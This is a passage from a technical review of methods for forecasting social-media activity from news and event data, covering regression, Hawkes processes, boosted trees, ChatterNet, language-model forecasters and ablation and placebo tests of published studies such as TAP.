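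Communities of activists for and against AI show why the distinction matters for forecasting. The news had almost the same direct effect on both, with the push rising to 112 times its normal level for supporters and 110 times for opponents. But activity among supporters peaked 2.9 days after the start of the event window and faded slowly, while activity among opponents peaked after 1.4 days. At the peak, each active supporter drew in about 1.8 others, compared with 1.1 for opponents. A model that used only the size of the initial reaction would have forecast the same decline for both.

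The design does not yet produce forecasts. The researchers refitted β for successive periods of a day or more and restarted the model from the observed activity each time, so its close fit to the data is little evidence of how accurate it would be a week ahead. They also chose 27 January because it was the day of peak public attention, which was known only afterwards. Because the model included only one push, it wrongly attributed the small reaction after the 20 January technical release to spreading between users.

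A forecaster could estimate β from a group's reaction to earlier events and apply it to a new one, but β may not carry over. When the researchers applied the model to engineers' posts about a "No Kings" rally in the United States in June 2025, the push rose to 210 times normal, but spreading between users fell almost to zero and nearly all the activity happened in one day. The study also needed the follow lists and post histories of tens of thousands of accounts, and only 11 of its 17 groups had enough repeated posting for a reliable fit.

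### Boosted trees

A regression gives each article the same effect whatever else is happening. A decision tree can divide the data by yes-or-no questions, such as "were there more than 500 articles yesterday?" and then "was activity already high?", and predict a different value for each combination of answers. XGBoost builds many trees, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier ones.

Suppose a topic draws 1,000 posts on ordinary days and 5,000 after heavy coverage, and the model starts by predicting 1,000 every day. Its forecasts for days after heavy coverage are 4,000 posts too low, and XGBoost fits the first tree to that error. It adds only a fraction of the tree's correction, say a tenth, so the forecast for those days rises to 1,400. The next tree corrects a tenth of the remaining 3,600, and after 100 trees almost no error is left. These small steps reduce the risk that one tree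 fits a chance pattern in the data too closely.

Tree models have trouble with events larger than any in the training data. If tomorrow's coverage is three times that of the heaviest day on record, the model above still forecasts 5,000 posts. A regression would extend the trend, which could make the forecast better or worse.

Mubang and Hall used boosted trees in VAM, the Volume-Audience-Match simulator. For each of the next 24 hours, VAM forecasts a topic's total activity, the number of returning users and the number of new users, using a separate XGBoost model for each of these 72 forecasts. A second part of VAM assigns the predicted actions to particular users.

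The researchers built 12 variants, with lookbacks of 24, 48 or 72 hours and different combinations of Twitter, Reddit and YouTube data. The largest Twitter and Reddit variant had 514 inputs, made up of seven hourly series over 72 hours and ten columns identifying the topic. To get enough training examples, they started a new one every hour and pooled all ten topics, which gave 31,210 examples from about four months. Neighbouring examples overlap almost completely, so there were far fewer separate bursts than examples.

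The best variant had a lower error than ARMA, the strongest benchmark, on 49 of 60 combinations of topic and measure. It did better on all ten topics for skewness, nine for mean absolute error and eight for RMSE, but only six for total volume. The total of 49 slightly overstates its advantage because the researchers selected this variant by its results on the same two test weeks.

The Twitter-only version already achieved most of the gain, so Reddit and YouTube helped less than that margin suggests. With a 72-hour lookback, adding either one improved the combined score by about the same amount, and adding both improved it less. The extra inputs made the forecasts' bursts more realistic, reducing the skewness error from 1.20 to 1.07 with Reddit and to 0.95 with YouTube. The Reddit input was one series for all ten topics, and the YouTube data amounted to about 37 videos and comments a day,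 compared with about 20,000 Twitter actions. VAM used no news data, but a forecaster could add article counts as further columns.

### ChatterNet: reading the news directly

Article counts don't capture what the articles are about. Dutta, Masud and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Exogenous and Endogenous Influence Combination for Social Chatter Intensity Prediction*, built a neural network called ChatterNet that takes their text as input. It predicts how many comments each new Reddit submission will receive over 30 days. The data covered 43 subreddits (Reddit's communities) and about 3.9 million English-language news articles. They trained and tuned the model on data from October 2018 and tested it on data from November.

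ChatterNet works in four steps:

1. A first set of text filters turns each news article and Reddit submission into a list of numbers. A filter slides along the text and gives a high score where it finds certain words or short phrases.
2. Two recurrent networks keep running summaries, one of the news and one of Reddit submissions. Each is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which combines its previous summary with the latest items and learns how much of the old one to keep. The summaries are updated every minute.
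3. A second set of filters scores each new submission, and the summaries adjust those filters. The submission's subreddit and its recent level of commenting also affect the score.
4. If some early comments are available, another recurrent network, an LSTM, combines their minute-by-minute counts with the score. The forecasting experiments in the next section use a pool of LSTM models called TAP.

The third step is the main idea. The weights of the adjusted filters are

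W = W_S ⊙ g(W_G G + W_V v)

W_S holds the fixed weights, G the two summaries and v the subreddit's description. The learned weights W_G and W_V turn G and v into multipliers, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The function g leaves positive numbers unchanged and divides negative ones by five. If a fixed weight of 0.2 responds to the word "ballot", the news summary might produce a multiplier of 4 during an election week, raising the weight to 0.8. A title containing "ballot" would then receive a higher forecast than it would in a quiet week.

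Dutta and colleagues removed each source of information in turn and measured the average percentage error.

| Version of ChatterNet | Error with no comments observed | Error after one hour of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 33.1 | 25.9 |
| Without news | 37.0 | 28.9 |
| Without the summary of Reddit submissions | 38.5 | 29.0 |
| Without either | 195.3 | 149.6 |

Removing the news summary raised the error by about 4 points before any comments arrived and 3 points after an hour. Removing both the news and Reddit summaries raised it far more than the separate removals would suggest. People often submit news stories to Reddit, so each summary can partly replace the other. Testing news in a model without Reddit history would therefore overstate the value of news.

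These percentages apply to ln(1 + comments), not to the number of comments, so the forecasts are much less precise than they sound. For a submission that receives 100 comments, the logarithm is 4.62, and an error of 25.9 per cent would mean a forecast of about 30 comments or about 330. The measure still suits this dataset, in which submissions averaged only about three comments each.

The value of news varied widely between communities, as these errors after one hour of comments show.

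| Subreddit | Complete | Without news | Without Reddit submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 23.4 | 38.1 | 25.6 |
| r/india | 27.0 | 39.2 | 32.8 |
| r/technology | 25.7 | 36.1 | 31.0 |
| r/soccer | 24.8 | 33.4 | 30.9 |
| r/worldnews | 24.9 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| r/AskReddit | 26.0 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| r/BitcoinAll | 28.0 | 27.0 | 27.1 |

Removing the news generally hurt forecasts most in communities that discuss current affairs and sport. In r/AskReddit, earlier submissions mattered slightly more than the news, and in r/BitcoinAll the model did better without the news. The loss was surprisingly small in r/worldnews, a forum devoted to news, possibly because its submissions already carry the headlines. Forecasters should therefore test whether news helps in a given community instead of judging by its subject.

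ChatterNet forecasts responses to individual submissions. To forecast a community's daily comments, the user would also have to predict how many submissions will appear and when their comments will arrive. Its advantage also depends on forecasting early, since a Hawkes model given 24 hours of comments beat ChatterNet given one hour. A forecaster who can wait a day may not need the news. Training took more than 13 hours per pass through the data on one graphics processor, so the 25 passes took about two weeks.

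### Language models that turn news into forecasts

Large language models can forecast from past counts and news articles in a single prompt, without training on the target series. The closest test to social-media activity uses weekly Google searches. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) introduced TimesX, a benchmark that pairs real series with real text. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) uses a version extended to March 2026, giving a model 96 past weeks of search interest in a topic and having it forecast the next 12. The prompt also includes about eight to ten dated news events, related series and the holidays in the forecast period.

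Testing such models on old data is difficult because their training data may include the outcomes. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* reports that errors rise markedly when the forecast period comes after the model's training data ends. A test on the Venezuelan crisis of 2019 would therefore be nearly worthless for a current language model, however carefully the researcher dated the articles. *Nexus* (2026), which combines numerical forecasts with event records, uses a benchmark with data from after September 2025. It leaves out newer models such as Claude Opus 5 because their training data overlap with the test period. Published results therefore tend to describe models that are no longer the strongest.

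Article dates can also leak information. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) collected 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied ChatterNet's news. Their stated publication dates ranged from 1995 to 2029, so the paper used the time Common Crawl collected each article instead. The paper is mainly about how more news can make a language model's forecasts less accurate.

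Some tests give the model news that a live forecaster would not yet have. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) forecasts prices on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi using articles from the three days before the price being predicted. Some of those articles may have been published after the last price the model receives, so the result is partly a conditional forecast. The test data also favour volatile prices with matching news, so any gain would probably be smaller on ordinary days.

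Forecasting is harder when the model must also find the relevant articles. In *Dr-CiK* (2026), the model must search a collection that mixes useful documents with irrelevant ones. Social-media forecasters face the same problem because they don't know in advance which articles will matter. *Forecasting the Buzz* (2025) applies language-model reasoning directly to platform data to forecast the popularity of hashtags.

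The clearest evidence on social-media counts is discouraging. *SURGE* (Su, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 817,442 posts about 67 events on Twitter, Reddit and Threads to test forecasts of daily activity a week ahead from the previous 14 days. Simple methods, such as repeating the last value, were among the best on mean absolute error. Trained models more often did best on squared error.

Su and colleagues then gave text to three models designed for news or reports. One improved consistently, a second barely changed, and the effect on the third was weak and uneven. The text came from the posts themselves, so the experiment did not test outside news. But it shows that a model built to use financial news may gain little from social-media text unless the model is changed.

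Replacing the articles with meaningless text helps show whether a model benefits from the news. If random text works just as well, the gain comes from the larger model and not from the news. In *Unlocking the Value of Text* (2026), real text gave a squared error 27.5 per cent lower than random text on an energy dataset and 12.8 per cent lower on the Social Good dataset. *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) raises the stricter question of whether the text helps more than a count of documents. Forecasters of social-media posts should ask this too, because counting articles takes very little computation.

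### Pretrained forecasters with outside inputs

Pretrained time-series models take numbers instead of articles, and the newest can use event counts without retraining. They compare past changes in the event counts with past changes in the target and apply the pattern to the forecast. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) lists Chronos and Sundial among the models that need retraining or cannot use outside inputs, and Chronos-2 and Moirai among those that can use them directly. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) instead places Moirai among the models that need retraining, so users may want to check what their version supports.

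*t₀* reports how much outside inputs improve one such model's forecasts, mostly on series about electricity, retail and the economy. Its skill score is the percentage reduction in error compared with repeating the last seasonal cycle.

| Type of outside input | Tasks | Skill without it | Skill with it | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes values known in advance | 30 | 36.7 | 43.0 | 19 |
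| Past values only | 12 | 32.9 | 35.6 | 9 |

News counts belong to the second type because nobody knows next week's count in advance. A calendar of elections or court dates belongs to the first type and may offer a larger gain. But the two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Outside inputs also made forecasts worse on 11 of the first 30 tasks, in one case by 15 per cent.

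Aligning the inputs in time matters as much here as in a simple correlation. Shifting the inputs by 16 hours roughly doubled the error on German electricity prices, so an hourly event series in the wrong time zone could be much less useful.

Cutting the same model's lookback to the last 64 values raised its error by only 3.7 per cent on daily and slower series, but by 42 per cent on hourly ones. That test used no outside inputs, and 64 days may include too few bursts to show how posts respond to events.

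How a model reports uncertainty also matters when forecasting spikes. The t₀ software cannot forecast percentiles above the 90th, so a request for the 99th returns the 90th. On a large set of public series, actual values exceeded this returned value about 11 per cent of the time. In a smaller comparison, Chronos-2, which was trained to predict the 99th percentile, came much closer to the expected 1 per cent, with about 1.6 per cent of values above its forecast.

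### Matching the design to the data

More complex designs need more examples of people reacting to events, which are usually scarcer than days or articles.

| Design | Data it needs | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with past events | Daily counts, several past bursts and, as a rule of thumb, ten days per coefficient | As a first test of any event signal |
| Hawkes process with outside input | Daily totals for posts and one outside series; the YouTube test used 90 days | When one outside series drives activity and reactions last for days |
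| Network model with a timed push | Follow lists and the time of every relevant post | To compare how groups react, not yet to forecast totals |
| Boosted trees | Thousands of rows, usually from several topics | With many candidate inputs and months of hourly data |
| ChatterNet | Millions of dated texts and about two weeks of computing | To rank new submissions early in communities that follow the news |
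| Language model with news | Dated articles and a test period after its training data end | For a few important topics with unusual events |
| Pretrained forecaster with outside inputs | A few dozen past values and carefully aligned inputs | When the history is too short to train a model |

At ten days per coefficient, the 53 days of Venezuelan data would allow a regression with only about five coefficients, such as a constant, two past days of posts and two past days of articles. Pooling the 18 topics would give 954 rows and make boosted trees possible, but all the topics would still share the same few political crises. A pretrained forecaster could work with the 53 days as they are, but it too would have to infer the effect of news from those crises.

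## Testing what events add to history

A model that uses both history and events can forecast well while gaining almost nothing from the events. To measure their contribution, the forecaster refits the model without them and compares the errors, a procedure called **ablation**. When Dutta and colleagues removed the news from ChatterNet, its error rose by 3 to 4 points. Many tests of event signals skip part of this procedure, which can make the signals look more useful than they are.

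### Fitting the same model twice

The versions with and without events should differ only in their event inputs. The forecaster has to refit the model without events, because setting them to zero in the fitted model introduces an error. The earlier regression forecasts 200 + 0.6 × yesterday's posts + 2 × yesterday's articles. After a quiet day with 1,000 posts and 100 articles, it forecasts 1,000 posts. With the articles set to zero, it forecasts 800 after the same day. Refitting would adjust the constant and remove this error.

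Both versions also need the same amount of tuning. If a researcher tries 30 settings for the version with events and only one for the history-only version, the extra tries may explain the gain. Neural networks need repeated runs, because they start from random weights and the same model can give a different error each time someone trains it. If ten history-only runs have errors between 95 and 105, a single run with events that has an error of 97 is no evidence that the events help.

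The forecaster should also compare the versions on many dates, because the result from a single test week mostly reflects what happened that week. The event signal may look valuable in a week when a crisis breaks out and only add noise in a quiet one. In a rolling test, the forecaster fits both versions on the data up to one date, forecasts the following week, scores the forecasts, then moves the date forward and repeats.

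### Allowing for luck

Both versions forecast the same weeks, so each week gives one difference, d: the history-only error minus the error with events. A positive d means that the events helped. If d̄ is the average over n weeks and s is the standard deviation of the differences, then

t = d̄ / (s/√n)

measures the size of the average gain relative to its uncertainty. Suppose ten weekly differences, in thousands of posts, are 1, −1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 0, 12, −2 and 0. The average gain is 1.2, s is about 4.0 and t is about 0.96. With ten weeks, researchers usually call a gain significant only if t exceeds about 2.3. All of the gain comes from the eighth week, and without that week the average is exactly zero.

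Event signals are likely to produce this pattern because they should help most in the few weeks with a major event. The number of major events in the test therefore matters more than the number of days. If the average gain is half of s, the test needs a little over 30 weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The formula assumes that the differences are independent. A forecaster who makes a new week-ahead forecast every day gets seven times as many differences, but neighbouring forecasts share six of their seven days. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard method for comparing forecasts, allows for the overlap by replacing s² with

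γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₍ₕ₋₁₎)

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences k forecasts apart, and h is the number of days in the horizon. When neighbouring differences are similar, this sum is larger than s² and t falls.

Forecasting several topics raises a similar problem. Eighteen topics over three weeks give 54 differences, but one crisis may affect all 18 topics, so the differences may not be independent. A cautious researcher first averages the topics within each week, which leaves three differences. A useless signal would still appear to help in all three weeks about one time in eight.

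### Moving events to the wrong dates

A **placebo test** measures how much of a gain depends on when the events happened. The forecaster gives the model real event data with false dates:

1. Move the whole event series by a random number of weeks, wrapping the end round to the beginning.
2. Refit the model with the same tuning as before and record its error.
3. Repeat with other shifts and count how often the misplaced events do as well as the real ones.

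Moving the series as a block preserves its bursts and most of its weekly rhythm. Shuffling individual days would break up the bursts, and the model might do worse for that reason alone.

Suppose the history-only model has an error of 100, the model with events has 90, and the models with misplaced events average 92. Only 2 points of the 10-point improvement depend on the timing of the events. The other 8 may come from the weekly rhythm of the news or from the extra flexibility of a model with more inputs.

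The test is weak when the data cover only a few weeks. Ten weeks allow only nine false whole-week shifts, so the true alignment of a useless signal would rank first by chance one time in ten. The forecaster can add other placebos, such as protest counts from a country with no connection to the topic.

### Scoring spike days and quiet days

An average error can hide gains on some days and losses on others. The figures for this invented month are average errors in posts per day.

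| Model | 27 quiet days | 3 spike days | All 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 500 | 20,000 | 2,450 |
| With events | 1,500 | 12,000 | 2,550 |

Adding events to the model reduces its error on spike days by 40 per cent but triples it on quiet days, so the overall error rises slightly. Someone who schedules extra staff for surges might still prefer the model with events.

The forecaster should report both scores. Scoring spike days alone would favour a model that forecasts a spike every day.

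### Early tests with news alone

Two studies from 2016 measured how well news predicts activity on Twitter, but neither reports a history-only model for comparison. *The News Cycle's Influence on Social Media Activity* (Yates, Joselow and Goharian, 2016) predicted the daily number of tweets about eight events. The researchers chose events that were almost absent from Twitter before the press covered them and that directly affected few people, so that nearly all the tweets would be reactions to news. They excluded events people could anticipate far in advance.

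Their model was a support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set margin and penalises complicated fits. Its inputs were the number of articles about the event, how positive or negative their wording was, and summaries of both over five days. The researchers trained it on the first part of each event and tested it on the rest. The last three columns give the normalised error, where lower is better.

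| Event | Days | Tweets in sample | Rank correlation of articles and tweets | Trained on first 10% | First 30% | First 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP oil spill | 44 | 42,695 | 0.60 | 0.314 | 0.185 | 0.232 |
| Yosemite hantavirus | 79 | 518 | 0.47 | 0.206 | 0.182 | 0.036 |
| 2012 meningitis outbreak | 182 | 2,874 | 0.46 | 0.226 | 0.119 | 0.095 |
| Hurricane Sandy | 284 | 46,505 | 0.63 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
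| Boston Marathon bombing | 89 | 13,875 | 0.95 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 0.045 |
| 2010 Haiti earthquake | 69 | 26,896 | 0.86 | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 2013 Midwest tornadoes | 42 | 35,828 | 0.79 | 0.221 | 0.202 | 0.138 |
| Sandy Hook shooting | 242 | 67,248 | 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.132 | 0.073 |

The average error falls from 0.19 to 0.08 as the training share grows, but the model may not have learned much. Attention to most events fades, so a later test period contains quieter days, which are easier to forecast. The size of the errors also depends on the scale, which the paper does not define. If the researchers divided by the range of daily tweets, a common choice, the score of 0.008 for Hurricane Sandy means an error of about 93 tweets a day, compared with an average of 164 tweets a day over the whole event, including the storm.

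Yates and colleagues also tried adding the counts and sentiment of past tweets, but this did not significantly improve the forecasts. Twitter history therefore added little to forecasts based on news, at least for events with no Twitter history before the news. This does not establish that news would improve forecasts based on Twitter history.

The paper is also unclear about when the inputs end. According to one passage, they end at least a day before the forecast day, but the list of inputs includes articles published on the forecast day. If the model used those articles, its forecasts are conditional on same-day news.

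The model failed to predict how much tweets about the oil spill would increase in late May 2010, when commentators suggested that the spill was larger than people had believed and discussed ways to plug the well. Article counts were always fairly low, which made it hard to estimate the size of a spike. The researchers suggested adding a measure of how much new information the articles contain.

In *Learning from the News*, Saleiro and Soares (2016) forecast whether six Portuguese public figures would receive many or few mentions on Twitter during the rest of the day. They used more than 150 million tweets and 5 million articles from 2013 to 2015. They tested their forecasts on all 365 days of 2015, training a new model for each person every month on the previous 24 months of data. Each model was a logistic regression that estimated the probability of many mentions using the number of articles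 about the person, the words and sentiment of the headlines, and the other names and subject tags in the articles.

A day counted as high if it had more mentions than the median day in the training data or, in two stricter versions, more than 65 or 80 per cent of training days. The table gives F1 for forecasts made at noon. The last row is a benchmark, calculated for this report, in which every day is forecast to be high. If a share p of days are high, that forecast has a precision of p, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p).

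| Person | Above the median | Above 65% of days | Above 80% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| António Costa, politician | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| José Sócrates, politician | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Pedro Passos Coelho, politician | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Jorge Jesus, football coach | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| José Mourinho, football coach | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Cristiano Ronaldo, footballer | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
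| Calling every day high | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

F1 falls as the threshold rises, but the politicians' margin over the benchmark grows from 0.03–0.10 to 0.20–0.23. News therefore seems more useful for identifying their busiest days than for telling ordinary days apart. The benchmark assumes that high days were as common in 2015 as in the training years, which may not be true for Costa, who became prime minister that November. If 70 per cent of his days in 2015 were high, calling every day high would score 0.82 and beat the model.

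News was least useful for forecasting when people were reacting to something they could watch live, such as a television debate or a football match. If Ronaldo scores three goals, the tweets appear almost immediately, before any article. Saleiro and Soares concluded that forecasting tweets about him well would need data from Twitter itself, which their model did not include.

They also compared types of input. At noon, with the median threshold, the names and subject tags in the articles alone did almost as well as all the inputs together, while article counts mattered less than the researchers had expected. A forecaster who finds that article counts don't improve on forecasts from history alone could try the names and tags before giving up on news.

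### The TAP experiment

Ng and colleagues compared models with and without events in their 2021 experiments. Their system, Topic Activity Predictors (TAP), has a pool of 12 LSTM networks for each platform. An LSTM processes a series one day at a time, with learned weights that control what it stores in memory and what it discards.

All 12 models receive the topic's history, including its daily shares and number of new users. Nine of them also receive one outside source: news articles with GDELT events, Reddit activity, or ACLED events. Each source has three models, which differ in their lookback and in how many days they forecast at once. The remaining three models use history alone. The researchers compared three variants:

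- **History-only (TAP-Endo):** for each topic and week, the system uses whichever of the three history-only models had the lowest RMSE in the week before the forecast.
- **Event-fed (TAP-Exo):** the system chooses in the same way among the nine models with outside data.
- **Averaged (TAP-Ens):** the forecast is the average of all nine event-fed models.

The test covered 18 topics about Venezuela and 12 about the China-Pakistan corridor, on both Twitter and YouTube. It ran for three consecutive weeks in each dataset, starting on 15 February 2019 for Venezuela and 14 July 2020 for the corridor. The researchers calculated the errors for each topic and week, then averaged them.

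The variants with events predicted one day at a time, so by the last day of the week they had received six days of events from inside the forecast period. A live forecaster would have this advantage only by updating the forecast every day, because a forecast of all seven days made at once could not use any of those events.

The event-fed variant also had more candidates, 27 compared with 9 for the variant without events. The researchers tried three network sizes for each model and used the validation week to choose among the candidates. That week's seven daily values are little evidence for such a choice. If daily errors were independent and followed a bell curve, an RMSE from seven days would typically be off by about 27 per cent by chance. Models that share the same history make similar errors, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

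For tweets about the Baloch people in Pakistan, the system chose ACLED for the first week, news for the second and Reddit for the third. Ng and colleagues interpret such changes as the system adapting to shifting influences, but random choice among three similar sources could produce the same sequence. The evidence for a stable link is better for tweets about the Uyghurs, where the system chose Reddit in all three weeks.

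### Results with and without events

The table gives the mean scores. Lower is better in every row.

| Dataset and platform | Measure | History-only | Event-fed | Averaged event-fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, Twitter | RMSE | 24,206 | 26,332 | 22,472 |
| | sMAPE | 88.3 | 91.6 | 78.7 |
| | APE of the total | 107.3 | 110.6 | 89.9 |
| Venezuela, YouTube | RMSE | 171.7 | 203.8 | 165.6 |
| | sMAPE | 69.1 | 80.9 | 66.8 |
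| | APE of the total | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.8 |
| China-Pakistan corridor, Twitter | RMSE | 2,560 | 3,066 | 2,950 |
| | sMAPE | 99.6 | 102.9 | 101.0 |
| | APE of the total | 102.4 | 76.3 | 146.3 |
| China-Pakistan corridor, YouTube | RMSE | 114.1 | 122.6 | 116.0 |
| | sMAPE | 69.5 | 83.6 | 78.7 |
| | APE of the total | 53.2 | 51.4 | 50.1 |

The single event-fed variant has an RMSE 7 to 20 per cent higher than the history-only variant in all four settings. The averaged variant does better than the history-only variant on every measure for Venezuela, but on the corridor data its RMSE is 15 per cent higher on Twitter and 2 per cent higher on YouTube.

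A few large topics can dominate these means. On Venezuelan Twitter, three of the 18 topics (the military, international aid and Guaidó's legitimacy) account for about three quarters of the gap in RMSE between the event-fed and history-only variants. Ng and colleagues therefore also ranked their three variants and three benchmarks on each topic, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). These are the average ranks by RMSE.

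| Dataset and platform | History-only | Event-fed | Averaged event-fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, Twitter | 3.0 | 3.55 | 1.61 |
| Venezuela, YouTube | 2.77 | 4.0 | 2.27 |
| China-Pakistan corridor, Twitter | 2.33 | 2.75 | 2.41 |
| China-Pakistan corridor, YouTube | 2.7 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The single event-fed variant again ranks behind history alone in every setting, while the averaged one leads in three of the four. When ranked by the error of the weekly total, however, the single event-fed variant is ahead of history alone in every setting except Venezuelan YouTube. These ranks suggest that events may help forecast the overall level of activity as well as its peaks.

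The paper's summary is more favourable to events. It reports that the "solutions" with outside data beat the model without it in 91 of 120 cases. The paper does not define a case, but thirty topics on two platforms make 60 series, so each series must count twice, perhaps once for each of two measures. The plural "solutions" may mean that a win by either the event-fed or the averaged variant was enough. If so, and if all three variants were equally good, one of the two with events would come first in two-thirds of cases by chance, which is 80 wins rather than 60. The 91 is higher, but the cases share the same few weeks and crises, so the margin is weak evidence.

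Most of the gain over the benchmarks on Venezuelan Twitter did not require event data. The history-only variant's RMSE was 10 per cent lower than that of the Hawkes process, the best of the three benchmarks, and the averaged variant's was 16 per cent lower.

### Separating events from averaging

The averaged variant differs from the history-only one in that it uses events and combines nine forecasts instead of choosing one. The RMSE results on Venezuelan Twitter lack a comparison that separates the effects of these two differences.

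| Method | History only | With events |
|---|---|---|
| One model, chosen on the previous week | 24,206 | 26,332 |
| Average of several models | Not reported | 22,472 |

Averaging usually reduces error even when the models have the same information, because some of their mistakes cancel. Suppose k forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², an average of zero and a correlation of ρ between any two. The variance of their average is

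σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With ρ = 0.8, averaging nine forecasts reduces the RMSE by about 9 per cent, and averaging three by about 7 per cent. The averaged variant beat history alone by 7 per cent on Venezuelan Twitter, so averaging three history-only forecasts might have done as well without any event data. But each of the nine models received only one of news, Reddit and ACLED, so the gain may instead come from combining the three sources.

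Ng and colleagues had already trained three history-only models, so they could have averaged those forecasts without further training. For a fairer comparison, they could have trained six more from different random starting weights and averaged all nine. A placebo test would also separate the two explanations. If averaging nine models with misplaced events gave the same gain, the events could not be responsible for it.

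A 2023 account of the project by Iamnitchi and colleagues, who include all three TAP researchers, does not settle the question. It reports the same errors on the total, and its only averaged model again combines models that use event data.

Averaging can also make forecasts worse. For tweets about the border dispute between China and India, the averaged variant had an RMSE of 5,791, compared with 2,820 for history alone and 1,460 for the single model with events.

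### The spike in tweets about aid

Aid to Venezuela was among the largest Twitter topics, averaging about 33,000 activities a day, and its biggest bursts fell in the test period. The variant that used news and ACLED followed these bursts more closely than history alone did, but its RMSE was 9 per cent higher (109,674 against 100,245). Both errors are about three times the topic's average daily activity, so a few extreme days determine most of the RMSE. A mistimed spike is also penalised twice, once on the day it was forecast and once on the day it occurred.

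Tweets about Hugo Chávez gave a similar result. The variant with event data, which used Reddit data in all three weeks, was the only model to forecast a large spike. Its timing was off by a few days, and its RMSE was 13,327, compared with 9,077 for ARIMA, which forecast an almost flat line.

Ng and colleagues judged the timing of these spikes from charts and did not score spike days separately. Counting a predicted spike as correct if it fell within a day or two of a real one would show whether the variant with event data predicted bursts reliably or only on the topics they plotted. Such a score would also count false alarms. On YouTube, the same variant overestimated activity about military desertions in the third week and had an RMSE of 39.3, compared with 26.9 for history alone.

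The clearest success for events was also on YouTube. For videos and comments about aid, the variant that used events had the lowest RMSE of the six methods, 425 compared with 531 for history alone. Reactions last longer on YouTube, with a median lifespan of nine days for a Venezuelan video and one day for a tweet, so a forecast that is a day late may matter less there. However, history alone did better on the other five Venezuelan YouTube topics with separately published scores.

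## Forecasting when the events have not happened yet

Many of the reported gains from event signals come from conditional forecasts. The TAP models, for example, received each previous day's events as the week unfolded, but someone forecasting the whole week in advance would not have those events.

Data from the forecast period can reverse the result of a test. Iamnitchi and colleagues simulated how users would respond to one another in the East African dataset and compared the simulated networks with the real ones. When they gave the simulator the true volume of activity for the test period, it beat the shifted baseline on six of the eight topics with published scores. When it used its own forecast of the volume, it beat the baseline on only two.

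### What conditional forecasts are good for

A conditional forecast suits an analyst explaining last month's spike, who already knows which events occurred. It also suits monitoring for activity that the news does not explain. A next-day warning can also use the previous day's events if the source publishes them in time, which GDELT usually does and ACLED usually does not.

A newsroom that decides on Monday how many people will work on Sunday needs a model that uses only information available on Monday. To test such a model, the forecaster should freeze every input on the day of the forecast and report the error separately for each day ahead, because an average over the week can hide the difference between a good forecast for Tuesday and a useless one for Sunday.

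Iamnitchi and colleagues call a forecast long-term if it receives no new counts or event data once it has begun, regardless of the length of the period it covers. Forecasts updated daily for three weeks are therefore short-term.

### Why long forecasts go flat

Iamnitchi and colleagues compared two versions of their LSTM models on Twitter activity in East Africa. One used event data from the previous three days to forecast the next day, and it generally followed the spikes. The other used 21 days of data to forecast the next 21 days, and its forecast was almost flat.

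The comparison appears only in charts of four topics, without error scores. It also changes the lookback and the horizon together, so it cannot separate their effects. The longer design has fewer training examples, because the 60 training days in that dataset contain 57 different four-day stretches but only 19 stretches of 42 days, and those 19 overlap heavily.

Even a model with unlimited training data would flatten its forecast, because a flat line is often the best single forecast when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a topic normally draws 10,000 posts a day, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a protest tomorrow that would raise the count to 60,000. The mean forecast is 0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 60,000 = 25,000 posts, which matches neither outcome. The table gives the average errors for three forecasts.

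| Forecast | Error if there is no protest | Error if there is a protest | Mean absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 27,400 |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 21,000 | 22,900 |
| 60,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 35,000 | 41,800 |

Minimising squared error therefore gives a forecast of 25,000, while minimising absolute error gives 10,000, which includes no spike. The absolute-error forecast switches to 60,000 only when the chance of a protest passes 50 per cent.

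Over a longer horizon, the forecaster is also unsure which day a protest will happen. A 5 per cent chance of a protest each day gives about a 30 per cent chance over a week, if the days are independent. The mean forecast is then 12,500 posts every day, a flat line slightly above normal. If organisers have announced a protest by the evening before, its probability may be 90 per cent. The mean forecast for the next day then jumps to 55,000, so a model with fresh event data and a one-day horizon can predict the spike.

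### Finding events with a date

Scheduled events are the easiest to add to a forecast. The forecaster gives the model a column that is 1 on the day of an election or court hearing and 0 otherwise, including on future days. The model can estimate the reaction only if the training data contain similar events. A forecaster can also ask people who follow the subject which events they expect, as the DEEP forecasting method does with journalists.

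Online discussion can reveal events that a calendar misses. *Can LLMs Forecast Internet Traffic from Social Media?* (Langlet, Burocchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for upcoming events likely to cause jumps in internet traffic. The system collected 38,000 web pages, including Reddit threads, the pages they linked to and Wikipedia articles. A language model extracted the headline, date and time of each upcoming event. Smaller models then estimated details such as the audience size, the countries where people would be interested and the likelihood that the event would happen as described. The system merged near-identical events on the same date, which left about 10,000.

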